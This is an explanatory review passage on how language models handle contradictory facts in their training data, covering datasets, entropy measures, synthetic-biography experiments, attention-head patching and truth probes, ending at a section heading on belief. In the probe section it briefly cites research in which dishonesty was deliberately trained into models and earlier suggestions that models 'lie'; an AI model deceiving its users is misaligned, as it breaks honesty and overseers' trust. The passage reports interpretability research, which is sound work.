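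A model can also encode a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the source text up to the point where the answer appears. It counts the fact as known only if the model can also answer questions about it in different phrasings and in both directions. In the strongest models, obscure facts were only a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. So a model might answer "Uppsala" when a question resembles the sentence it learned from, and guess "Lund" when it doesn't, even if no training document gave Lund as the answer.

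The order of names in a sentence has a similar effect. According to *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), models recognise a fact more readily when the sentence runs from a common name to a rare one than the reverse. If that holds for Ada Brandt, a model should more readily accept "Uppsala awarded Ada Brandt a doctorate" than "Ada Brandt took a doctorate at Uppsala". The two statements are equivalent, so a model could answer inconsistently even if nothing in its training text contradicts either.

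It is hard to tell from inconsistent answers alone whether a model learned conflicting facts, never learned the fact, or recalls it poorly. Telling these apart requires evidence about the training text, which most developers don't release.

### Edit histories as a stand-in for the corpus

Marjanović and colleagues looked for that evidence in the edit histories of Wikipedia and Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies it. Their dataset, DynamicQA, has three kinds of question:

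- 2,500 *static* questions, on facts that nobody has edited in Wikidata.
- 2,495 *temporal* questions, on facts with several edits, up to a maximum of 23.
- 694 *disputable* questions, drawn from Wikipedia articles on controversial subjects. An editor had replaced one word with another and a second editor had changed it back, so the two words serve as rival answers.

The researchers reasoned that a fact that has been edited many times probably appears in several versions in the training text. They measured the resulting spread of answers with semantic entropy.

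*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced this measure to deal with the fact that one answer can take many forms. "Uppsala", "Uppsala University" and "She studied at Uppsala" are different strings, and an ordinary entropy calculation would treat them as disagreement. To avoid this, one samples several answers to the same prompt and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. The probability of a group *g* is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and the semantic entropy is

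*SE* = −Σ *p*(*g*) ln *p*(*g*).

It is zero if every answer means the same. For Ada Brandt, a sixty-forty split gives 0.67 and a 95-to-5 split gives 0.20. Five equally probable universities give 1.61, so by this measure the model that knows nothing looks more conflicted than the one that learned from contradictory documents. (A high value is no proof of suspended judgment either.)

Marjanović and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from three models with about 7 billion parameters. They also showed each model a Wikipedia passage containing the answer, and a version with a similar but different answer swapped in. For Ada Brandt, the altered version would be her biography with "Oslo" in place of "Uppsala". They called a model "persuaded" if it switched to the passage's answer after giving a different one without the passage, and "stubborn" if it kept its original answer. Each table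 cell lists results for Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2, in that order.

| | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a passage | 13.1 / 9.0 / 12.4% | 10.4 / 7.2 / 8.7% | not scored |
| Semantic entropy score, no passage | 17.7 / 11.5 / 10.4 | 17.4 / 11.7 / 11.1 | 19.0 / 12.4 / 10.4 |
| Persuaded by the passage | 78.4 / 70.5 / 61.5% | 61.0 / 51.6 / 44.8% | 63.8 / 62.5 / 59.5% |
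| Stubborn | 6.2 / 5.4 / 6.9% | 9.4 / 7.0 / 7.5% | 9.4 / 6.5 / 7.4% |

The researchers conclude that models show more intra-memory conflict on facts that change or that people dispute. The entropy scores support this only weakly. Llama-2 scored lower on temporal facts than on static ones, and Qwen2 scored about the same on disputable facts as on static ones. The scores also did not rise with the number of edits, and the researchers concede that factors other than conflict probably affect the scores.

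Another problem with the scores is that the paper's formula averages −ln *p*(*g*) over the groups with equal weight, instead of weighting each group by its probability. As a result, a sample containing both universities would score 0.71 for the sixty-forty split and 1.52 for the 95-to-5 split, although the sixty-forty split is more uncertain and should score higher. The entropy of ten answers also can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3, but the published scores run from 10 to 19, so they must largely reflect how improbable the individual answers were as strings of text.

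The result was clearer in the passage experiment, where all three models adopted the passage's answer less often for temporal facts than for static ones, by 17 to 19 percentage points. For Llama-2, the number of edits predicted how far a passage moved the model's answers better than popularity or entropy did, although the correlation was modest (−0.27). Stubbornness rose by only 1 to 3 points, which is weak evidence that a model is harder to persuade when it has stored two answers instead of one. Most of the shortfall came from cases where the model was neither persuaded nor stubborn, usually because it gave a third answer. The passages about temporal facts may simply have been harder to read.

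*Memory vs. Context?*, a later study of 31 models, finds that models generally favour the memorised answer over the prompt more strongly as the topic's frequency in the training data rises, though model families differ widely. Rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose to the prompt can also substantially change how much a model relies on memory. A model's resistance to new information is therefore a poor gauge of conflict unless one holds frequency and wording fixed.

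An edit count is useful as a stand-in for contradictions in training text because anyone can look it up, even when a model's training text is secret. But it only records what happened to one database entry. An edit might fix a typo, add a second correct answer or record a real change in the world, and only some of these leave contradictory claims on the web. DynamicQA's sample prompt is about who produced the 1997 film *Titanic*. The answer can't have changed since, so any edits to it would be corrections or additions. The disputable questions have a similar weakness, because the annotation rules made an exception for pairs like "Danish" and "Scandinavian", which can both be right.

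Training documents can also contradict each other about a fact that nobody has edited in Wikidata. If someone entered Ada Brandt's university there and nobody changed it afterwards, DynamicQA would class the fact as static, regardless of what the hundred documents say. Semnani and colleagues checked a set of questions designed to have unique answers and found that 4.0 percent of the answers contradicted something else in Wikipedia. At that rate, about a hundred of DynamicQA's 2,500 static questions would have conflicting answers. That much contamination is tolerable, but the 4.0 percent covers only Wikipedia, and nobody knows the figure for the rest of the web.

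A worse problem is that the models got about nine in ten of these questions wrong without a passage, so for most of them there may have been no stored answer to conflict with. DynamicQA is decent evidence that models handle frequently edited facts differently, but it can't show that contradictory memories are the reason.

### Searching the training text

For a few models, such as OLMo, anyone can search the training text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes a model's answer and finds where the same string of words appears in the training data. This works for a sentence about the building of the Space Needle, but it misses documents that word the fact differently. *InfiniSearch* (2026) breaks an answer into separate claims, searches for documents on each one and ranks them by relevance. In the example it reports, the search found an average of 179 documents for each of eleven claims,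 and these were more relevant than the verbatim matches.

Both tools start from the model's output. Tracing the answer "Uppsala" will mostly turn up documents containing that answer, so finding a conflict requires tracing the rival answer as well, then counting the documents that contain each.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, did such a count for 12 disputed medical claims, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. They searched open training corpora for documents in which a claim's two key terms appeared close together, and had GPT-4o classify a sample as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. The corpora generally contained documents on both sides. In Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo, an estimated 46,000 documents supported the link between vaccines and autism, 31 percent of those that took a side. The share was 66 percent for the claim that magnets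 relieve arthritis and 61 percent for the claim that fluoride causes cancer.

They then asked four models about each claim in two ways. When the question was neutral ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?"), 10 percent of the answers supported the claim, compared with 31 percent when the question presupposed it ("How does X cause Y?"). This shows how much wording can change a model's answers on a subject where its training text is divided, although the presupposition means the two questions aren't paraphrases.

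The models' answers somewhat followed the balance of the documents. None of the three models with open training data denied the claims about magnets or fluoride, which had the most lopsided support. But over all 12 claims, the correlation between the share of supporting documents and the models' support for the claim was only 0.28. With so few claims, it would have to be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant. The correlation with the raw number of supporting documents was −0.20, which fits the idea that a claim's share matters more than its total. Jia and colleagues also found that the supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and seldom from research papers. A model might treat a blog and a journal differently, in which case counting documents would not be enough to explain its answers.

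### Rival biographies in different styles

To test whether models do treat them differently, researchers can run a controlled experiment in which they write the contradictory texts themselves, but few have done so. Pham and colleagues, reviewing the field in January 2026, named only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict, DynamicQA and *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024).

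Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then wrote a second version of each person with all five details changed. In one experiment, five biographies in newspaper style gave one version of a person, and five in the style of a novel gave the other. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B (trained it further) on all ten, then compared the probabilities it gave to two short test sentences. For example, one sentence said that the person studied at the university in the newspaper-style biographies, and the other named the university in the novel-style ones.

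A model that matches the frequencies in its training text should favour each version about half the time, because five texts support each one. Llama-2 favoured the newspaper version in 63.9 percent of comparisons. It also favoured newspapers over social media (60.7 percent) and correct spelling over bad spelling (59.5 percent), but had almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3 percent). In the Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

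The model may have favored the newspapers' version because the plain test sentences resembled newspaper text. To check, the researchers rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel. If the model simply recalls the source whose style matches the test sentence, its preference for newspapers should have shrunk or reversed. Instead, it was 64.8 percent. The researchers conclude that the style of the test sentence has no significant effect, but the figures for the separate details don't support that conclusion.

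| Detail | Newspaper version preferred, plain test sentence | Newspaper version preferred, novel-style test sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 80.1% | 57.0% |
| Birthplace | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| University | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| Major | 63.7% | 83.5% |
| Employer | 55.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 63.9% | 64.8% |

The average hardly moved because a large fall for birth dates and a large rise for majors nearly cancelled out. If both tests covered the same people, the model must have changed its ranking of the two versions in at least 23 percent of the comparisons on birth dates, 20 percent of those on majors, and 10 percent of those across all five details. Averaging hid the effect of rewording on benchmark accuracy in the same way.

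The result counts against the simple idea that a question worded like a novel makes the model repeat what the novels said, because only the birth dates moved in the direction that idea predicts. If anything, the result shows that wording matters, since a new test sentence changed the ranking of the rival claims about many of the people when the evidence was evenly balanced. The test of register also wasn't very clean, because the two styles had similar phrasing. The novel-style sentence about universities says the person "embarked on a journey of knowledge", while the paper's own sample of newspaper style has someone who "embarked on a scholarly path".

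Li and colleagues suggest that models prefer newspapers because they learn during training which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the data, and then give more weight to new claims in texts of that kind. They tested this by creating a preference between made-up sources. Each biography now began with a source, such as "According to" followed by the name of an invented newspaper from group A or group B. For some of the people, additional biographies without a source mostly supported one group's version, for example nine agreeing with the group A paper and one with the group B paper. For the others, there were only two conflicting biographies, one from each group.

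In those tied cases, the model preferred neither group when the extra biographies elsewhere had backed both equally. When they had mostly backed group A, it preferred group A's claims about the tied people too. The effect also appeared when the only clue was whether the volume number of a single newspaper was above or below 1,000. The preference for newspapers over novels vanished when the extra biographies supported both styles equally, and it reversed when nine out of ten supported the novels.

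This differs from frequency matching. For the tied people, each answer appears once, so the model's choice depends on how well each source agreed with the rest of the data about other people. If the forty Lund documents came from a type of source that usually agrees, and the sixty Uppsala documents from one that doesn't, the model could answer Lund even though fewer documents support it. It is uncertain how far this carries over to real models, because the researchers fine-tuned a finished model on artificial biographies. They acknowledge that they didn't run the experiment in pretraining, where the natural preferences are supposed to arise.

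### Right and wrong solutions

Neither version is true in Li and colleagues' biographies. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov asks whether truth gives a claim any advantage when true and false claims match in frequency and style. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one set of corpora, the errors are random and differ from problem to problem. In another set, they are coherent, meaning that the same false rule produces the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

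The score is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false)),

where the sum runs over every wrong solution that the error generator could have written for that problem, about 12 on average for the random errors. A model that matches frequencies gives half its probability to the correct solution and half to the wrong one it was trained on. It therefore scores exactly 50 percent, however many other errors were possible. Anything reliably above that is a preference for the correct solution that frequency can't explain.

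| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

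At 86 million parameters, the model assigns 59.0 percent of the probability to the correct solution when the competing errors are random. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4 percent. In log-odds, 59 percent is a lead of 0.36, so being correct gave a slightly smaller advantage in this experiment than the 0.41 that Uppsala gets from having sixty documents out of a hundred.

The third and fourth columns show how much the usual comparison with a single wrong solution inflates the preference for the correct one. A model that hasn't memorised which error goes with which problem spreads its probability over many errors, including ones that appear nowhere in the corpus. At 86 million parameters, the model puts very roughly 59 percent of its probability on the correct solution, 17 percent on the error from the corpus and 24 percent on errors it never saw. The usual comparison ignores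 that 24 percent and gives the correct solution 59 / (59 + 17), or about 78 percent. Counting how many pairs the correct solution wins exaggerates the preference further, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Measured from the 50 percent baseline, these methods overstate the preference three- or fourfold.

This had misled Krestnikov himself. An earlier version of the paper reported that the correct solution won 47 percent of pairs when the corpus used one false rule and 79 percent when it used two. He took this as evidence that models favour truth because it is easier to compress. Measured by share, the change was from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. He withdrew the argument, and compression, though still in the title, is now only a motivation for the work.

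Small models assign some probability to strings that weren't in their training data, so their scores below 50 percent don't mean that they prefer errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1 percent, while the largest gave it 99.7 percent.

Models of every size showed no preference for correct solutions over false ones that followed the main coherent rules. The scores were just under 50 percent because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model scored 49.3 percent. He reports one exception, which he cannot explain. When the false rule added a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and left the remaining steps correct, the largest model favored the correct solution, with a score of 55.6 percent.

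What seems to matter is whether the model can predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution held 54 to 57 percent against unpredictable errors and 49 to 51 percent against a single coherent rule. When one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, its share fell to 43 to 45 percent. (It still beat the particular error the digit picked out. Much of the loss went to other errors, and it may partly reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic.)

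Frequency still strongly affected the model's preferences. With four different random errors for every correct solution, matching the frequencies would give the correct solution 20 percent of the probability, and the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36 percent. That is a clear advantage for the correct solution, but the errors together still had most of the probability. The correct solution had no such advantage when the errors were coherent. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent it did so in 90 percent of pairs.

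### From algebra to universities

A model that learns to multiply can work out the right answer to each problem, but it has to memorise random errors one by one. This difference plausibly explains the 59 percent, but it has no obvious counterpart for Ada Brandt. Nothing in the question "Where did Ada Brandt take her doctorate?" implies Uppsala, so the model has to memorise it just as it would have to memorise Lund. There is therefore little reason to expect the model to favour the correct answer just because it is correct.

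Krestnikov also tested real prose, using Wikipedia paragraphs with the names changed. When he made the same substitutions everywhere, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models showed no preference for the genuine paragraphs, choosing them in 46 to 49 percent of pairs. This supports the result from the coherent rules. He could draw no conclusion about random substitutions, because even a paragraph with a single name had about 2,800 possible replacements, and a model trained only on genuine text put 5.6 percent of the probability on the right one.

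The scoring lesson also applies here. A measure of the model's preference between Uppsala and Lund should add up the probabilities of all the universities it might name. Otherwise, guesses spread across many universities will be mistaken for confidence in Uppsala. The result for coherent errors is less certain to apply, because a false rule covers thousands of problems while the claim about Lund concerns only one chemist. The forty dissenting documents do resemble a coherent error in having only one false form, since they all name the same university.

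The truth about a person could gain an advantage from related facts in other documents. These may say that Ada Brandt's supervisor taught at Uppsala and that she published her first papers from a laboratory there. The model could then partly predict "Uppsala" from what else it has learned about her, but not an isolated "Lund". Krestnikov's experiments don't test this, and he leaves open what happens when whole systems of real-world claims compete. A fabricated biography that also moved the supervisor and the laboratory to Lund would presumably have the same advantage, especially if its author were equally consistent about everyone else in the department.

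## Finding the competing claims inside the model

Researchers can examine how an open model computes an answer. If the Uppsala and Lund documents both left a trace in the parameters, the two claims should compete somewhere in that computation.

### Layers, heads and the logit lens

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The network keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and every layer adds to the values in that list. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which transforms each token's list separately. In "Ada Brandt took her doctorate at", attention heads can bring information about Brandt to the word "at", where the model has to predict a university. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score every token in its vocabulary,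 then converts the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens is a technique that applies this last step early. It takes the list *x* after layer ℓ and computes

*P*(ℓ) = softmax(*W* *x*(ℓ)),

where *W* is the matrix the model itself uses to calculate the final scores, and softmax is the function that converts scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The lens also works on the output of a single head. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), the output of some heads for the prompt "The capital city of Japan is" decodes to words like "cities".

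### A thousand people with two biographies

Pham and colleagues used the lens on their model trained on contradictory biographies and on its twin. The training text covered a thousand invented people with two biographies each and another thousand with only one. For example, Niels Cavalli studied economics at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and finance at the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. Because the university names are nonsense, the models could not have learned these claims earlier. Each name also begins with a different token, so the researchers could track a claim by its first token alone. They further trained four existing models this way: GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2-1B, OPT-2.7B and Qwen3-4B.

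The training worked as intended. GPT-2 XL gave the two claims average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3-4B gave both 0.37. This nearly even split is what frequency matching predicts when each claim has one document. But the split was less even for individual people. In GPT-2 XL, the probabilities of the two claims about a person differed by 0.27 on average, so one might have been 0.56 and the other 0.29.

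The wording often affected which claim ranked first. The researchers tested the models on each person with five differently worded biographies, each cut off just before the disputed detail. Each claim ranked first at least once for 49 percent of the people in GPT-2 XL, and for 65 to 69 percent in the other three models. This is the best evidence so far that contradictory training text can cause inconsistent answers, at least when the rival claims are evenly matched.

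The researchers then used the lens to measure entropy, the spread of the next-token probabilities, after each layer. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, numbered from 0. Entropy fell at the same rate in the model and its twin until layer 40. From there, the twin's entropy kept falling towards zero, while the entropy of the model with conflicting biographies rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. The other three models also diverged from their twins only in the last few layers.

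Pham and colleagues conclude that the model settles on a prediction early and that the conflicting claim arises only near the end, but their measurement doesn't quite show this. Both claims might be present much earlier in a form that the lens can't decode, and the researchers acknowledge that the lens is less reliable in early layers. Layer 40 is where the competition becomes visible in the next-token probabilities.

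### Switching the answer

Activation patching tests whether a component affects the answer, which the lens doesn't show. Researchers replace the component's output and see what changes. Suppose the model answers "Lund" to the Ada Brandt prompt. They run the model on a prompt about a different person, an Uppsala graduate whose biography has no conflicting versions, and save one component's output. They then rerun the Ada Brandt prompt with the saved output in place of the original. If the answer switches to "Uppsala", that component can determine the answer.

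The other graduate may differ from Brandt in many ways, so Pham and colleagues also tried cross-model patching, which uses the output saved from the twin on the same Ada Brandt prompt. They tested it on the roughly 500 people for whom the model gave the claim its twin had never seen, and measured how often patching switched the answer to the other claim. For each person, they patched either the attention part of a single layer or the 30 heads across the network that contributed most to the unwanted answer. They repeated the experiment on real subjects from DynamicQA, with contradictory passages they had altered themselves.

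| Model | Invented people, best single layer | Invented people, 30 heads | Real subjects, best single layer | Real subjects, 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 68.1% | 14.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 80.5% | 42.5% | 52.6% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 97.8% | 30.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 92.1% | 27.4% | 35.4% |

A layer in these models has 25 to 32 heads, so the selected heads didn't do better just because there were more of them. But they also came from several layers, and the researchers admit they can't separate the benefit of this from the benefit of choosing individual heads. When they patched only the five strongest heads in a single layer, the success rate fell to between 11 and 49 percent.

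The twin was also trained on fewer biographies, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore trained another twin for two of the models, assigning the removed facts to new people so that the number of documents stayed the same. The results hardly changed. The figures for GPT-2 XL are less trustworthy than the rest, because even on people with only one biography, it and its twin had the same most probable token 86 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the other pairs.

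A method called JUICE switched even more answers in some models. It multiplies by five the output of the heads that favour the wanted claim, and it succeeded for 84 to 99 percent of the invented people. This is useful for steering a model, but it is weak evidence of how the model normally works, because amplifying whatever favours a claim is almost bound to make the model state it.

Removing heads is more informative, because it adds no information to the model. Zeroing the output of the 30 heads that most favoured the unwanted claim switched the answer for 43 to 65 percent of the invented people. Some of those heads favoured both claims. When the researchers left these in place and removed only the heads specific to one claim, the success rate rose to between 67 and 99 percent, even with far fewer heads removed. The rival claim must therefore have been available in the same calculation,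 even though the model didn't give it as the answer. On real subjects, removing the specialised heads switched only 20 to 51 percent of the answers.

Pham and colleagues attribute the weaker results on real subjects to pretraining, where both answers may already have appeared an unknown number of times. If so, the twin was also trained on both answers, just not on the passages the researchers added.

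### Do separate circuits carry the two claims?

If a model had a general mechanism for resolving contradictions, the same heads should affect its answers about many people. Pham and colleagues looked for heads that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the 1,000 invented people with conflicting biographies. They found 5 in GPT-2 XL, 14 in OPT, 24 in Qwen and 27 in Llama. Patching only these heads switched the answers for 5 percent of the invented people in GPT-2 XL, 33 percent in OPT, 52 percent in Qwen and 47 percent in Llama. For real subjects, the highest figure was 29 percent.

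They conclude that a dedicated circuit (a group of components that work together on one task) is unlikely, though they describe their search as coarse. The evidence for this conclusion is weak in Qwen's case, since 24 shared heads did almost as well as its best layer. Even a high figure wouldn't have proved that such a circuit exists, because heads that matter for everyone may simply carry the names of universities and companies to the end of the sentence, whether or not the training text contains a contradiction.

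Their explanation is that separate circuits retrieve the competing claims, and the model gives whichever claim the prompt activates more strongly. This fits the removal results and the switches between templates. However, the explanation requires the Lund heads to become more active when the wording changes, and the head experiments don't show this because they compare heads that favour different answers under the same prompt.

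A head's role may also change with the wording. *Memory vs. Context?* describes research on conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, in which heads that promoted the memorised answer could switch to promoting the prompt's answer when the degree of conflict changed slightly. If competing memories behave similarly, a head that promotes "Lund" under one wording may not do so under another.

The experiments also patched only attention heads, and only at the last token of the prompt. Earlier research suggests that MLPs help recall facts, so the heads may be passing on claims that the model stores elsewhere. Even if the two claims pass through different heads, they could be stored in the same place.

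The contradictions came from an unusual training setup, in which the models went through the biographies 20 or 40 times during a short period of further training after pretraining. A model pretrained on sixty Uppsala documents and forty Lund documents scattered among trillions of tokens might store the conflicting claims quite differently from these models. The weaker results on real subjects are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

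Yu and colleagues compared wordings of the same question inside a model. In three examples, the original and the paraphrase produced similar preferences in the early and middle layers, then diverged in the later ones. This matches where Pham and colleagues found that answers separate, but three examples can't establish a general pattern. The examples also may not involve competing memories. In one, the correct answer was "Greek" but the paraphrase produced "film", which doesn't seem to be a competing answer to the same question.

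### Whether a fact stays put

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, compared wordings on a much larger scale. They wanted to know whether a model's internal representation of a fact stays the same when the question changes. They collected 2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems, and varied each question in four ways: by paraphrasing it, changing its format, adding context, or translating it. Their measure, latent state stability, works as follows:

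1. Record the model's list of numbers at the last token of the question, just before it begins to answer, and average the lists within each kind of variation.
2. Remove the shift that a kind of variation causes for all items, such as the general difference between English and French questions, using an estimate from other items.
3. Measure how far the item still is from its position under the original question.
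4. Divide by the typical distance between two different items of the same type, for example two people's native languages.

Combining the results across variations and the last quarter of the layers gives the drift *D*, and the stability score is

stability = 1/(1 + *D*).

An item that doesn't move scores 1, and one that moves by the typical distance between two different items scores 0.5. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on factual questions, a drift of about 1.4 times that distance. This is a lot of movement, given that the shared shifts, which accounted for 93 to 96 percent of the squared drift, had already been removed.

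Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to remain correct after a change of wording if an item was stable. Among items it answered correctly in their original form, it answered 83.8 percent of the variations correctly for stable items and 66.3 percent for unstable ones. The researchers used different kinds of variation to compute stability and to test accuracy, so the result isn't circular.

But most of this could be predicted without looking inside the model. Shi and colleagues built a predictor of failures from features of the model's output. It scored 0.715 for Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and adding the stability score raised that only to 0.717. Another measure, which tracks whether the facts within a group keep their relative positions, helped slightly more, and adding both measures raised the score to 0.733.

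Larger models were not reliably more stable. On factual questions, the Llama models' stability scores rose steadily, from 0.43 at 1 billion parameters to 0.64 at 70 billion. OLMo-2's score rose from 0.30 at 1 billion parameters to 0.56 at 13 billion, then fell to 0.44 at 32 billion, even though its accuracy kept improving.

Shi and colleagues also used activation patching. While the model processed a reworded question, they replaced its activations at the last token with those from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this recovered the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when the activations came from a question about a different fact of the same type. Around the middle of the network, the two kinds of patch did about equally well (38 and 36 percent). Late patches would be expected to work partly because the activations at the last token largely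 determine the output by then. Still, the results place the information about a particular fact late in the calculation, as Pham and colleagues' experiments do.

A low stability score wouldn't show that a model had stored conflicting claims about Ada Brandt. The model's representation of her might move because the wording favours the Lund documents, or because the model had learned little about her. Shi and colleagues give examples in which the representation moved towards a competing answer. One model correctly named Nickelodeon as the network of the TV series *Zoey 101*, but switched to MTV when asked in another language. But they chose these examples after seeing the errors and did not check whether any training document made the wrong claim.

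### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Researchers can also look for a claim inside a model by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers for a statement and predicts whether the statement is true. Early studies found that probes sometimes disagreed with the model's own answers and tended to be more accurate, which led some researchers to suggest that models "lie". *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) offered other explanations for the disagreement. Often the probe was better calibrated on uncertain answers, meaning that its confidence better matched how often it was right. In other cases, the probe was more accurate on some questions and the model's answers were more accurate on others.

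In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define how well a model knows a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one gets the higher score. If the correct answer is Uppsala, the incorrect ones are Lund, Oslo and Copenhagen, and only Lund scores higher than Uppsala, the result is two thirds. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, and the model has "hidden knowledge" if the probe ranks answers better than any method based on outputs.

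The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. The probe's result was on average 40 percent higher than the best output-based result, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model could therefore keep answering "Lund" even though a probe could use its internal numbers to rank "Uppsala" higher.

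*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that such knowledge may be hidden only from certain prompts, and that a better prompt would bring it out. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question, so their results can't rule this out. However, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also found no significant effect of phrasing on recall in 104 statistical tests. Those tests compared overall performance under two styles of phrasing, so they could miss changes in the recall of individual facts that cancelled each other out.

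Probes are a limited test for competing claims because researchers train them on examples labelled true or false. They learn to detect whatever distinguishes correct answers, whether or not the model uses it. If a probe favours the Uppsala claim, the model may still contain the Lund claim. The result also doesn't show that the model believes the Uppsala claim, since establishing belief would require further criteria.

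Probes can also be sensitive to wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a probe almost perfectly detected dishonesty that researchers had trained into several models, but performed almost at chance on paraphrased questions. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that internal states contain a great deal of information about errors, but that detectors built on this information also generalise poorly.

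When a probe fails on altered statements, the fault could lie with the probe or with the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by training new probes on the altered statements as well as testing on them. The probes still got worse as the statements became less like ordinary text, even for questions the model had answered correctly. The decline was greatest for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. But the alterations included typos, machine translation and Yoda-style word order, so the result may not carry over to ordinary paraphrases. More encouragingly, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently when a statement is negated, and that probes trained on simple statements also work on questions and answers.

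### One weighted store or several

If the model has stored both claims about Ada Brandt, it might hold them in a single store that gives each claim a weight, with the question's wording affecting which claim is favored. Or it might hold them in separate stores, with the wording determining which store supplies the answer.

The way a transformer adds up its components' outputs makes the difference easier to state. For any wording *w*, the log-odds of Uppsala over Lund are very nearly a sum over components *c*:

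log-odds under *w* = *b* + Σ [*u*(*c*, *w*) − *l*(*c*, *w*)],

where *u* and *l* are what the component adds to the scores of "Uppsala" and "Lund", and *b* is a constant. This holds however the model stores its facts. One can therefore always make a list of heads that favour Uppsala and another of heads that favour Lund, and the lists alone are no evidence of separate stores.

By removing an average of 7 to 14 specialised heads, Pham and colleagues could usually disable one claim about an invented person without damaging the other. That should be hard if the two claims depended on exactly the same components. But more than half of the heads they had originally selected favoured both claims, and real subjects had even fewer specialised heads. The two claims probably share most of their mechanism, with a few heads specific to each, at least for contradictions that researchers add after pretraining.

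To find out how the wording affects the answer, one would take a person for whom the answer switches and compare the terms of the sum under both wordings. If small changes across the shared heads add up to the switch, a single weighted store is a sufficient explanation. If the Lund heads are active under one wording and almost inactive under the other, separate stores become more plausible. One could then remove those heads and try a third wording. If the model still answered "Lund", it would have another route to that claim.

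The logit lens alone wouldn't be enough for this experiment. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a test where Llama-3.2-3B had to count repeated tokens, and the correct answer was 10. Under two wordings of the instruction, the lens ranked "10" highest among digit strings at the input to the same late layer, but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other. Two prompts can therefore share a leading candidate while the rest of the internal state differs in ways that change the answer.

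Experiments on attention heads could show that the two claims travel by different routes, but showing that they are stored separately would also require interventions on the MLPs, including at the tokens of Brandt's name. Even separately stored claims might not be fragments in the philosophical sense, because a fragment has to be coherent and guide behaviour, and these experiments test only the next few words about a single detail.

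## Deciding whether the model believes one of the claims

Even if researchers could identify every component that pushes the model towards "Uppsala" or "Lund", that wouldn't show whether it believes either claim. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to tracks in the snow, from which a hiker can learn about the local wildlife even though the snow has no beliefs about it. A model might likewise carry information about Ada Brandt without having any beliefs about her.

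Philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Some identify it with a pattern of dispositions, some with an internal representation that plays a certain role, and some start from degrees of confidence. To apply each account to the model, suppose we give it ten checked wordings of the question about Brandt's doctorate and, under greedy decoding, it answers "Uppsala" to seven and "Lund" to three.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

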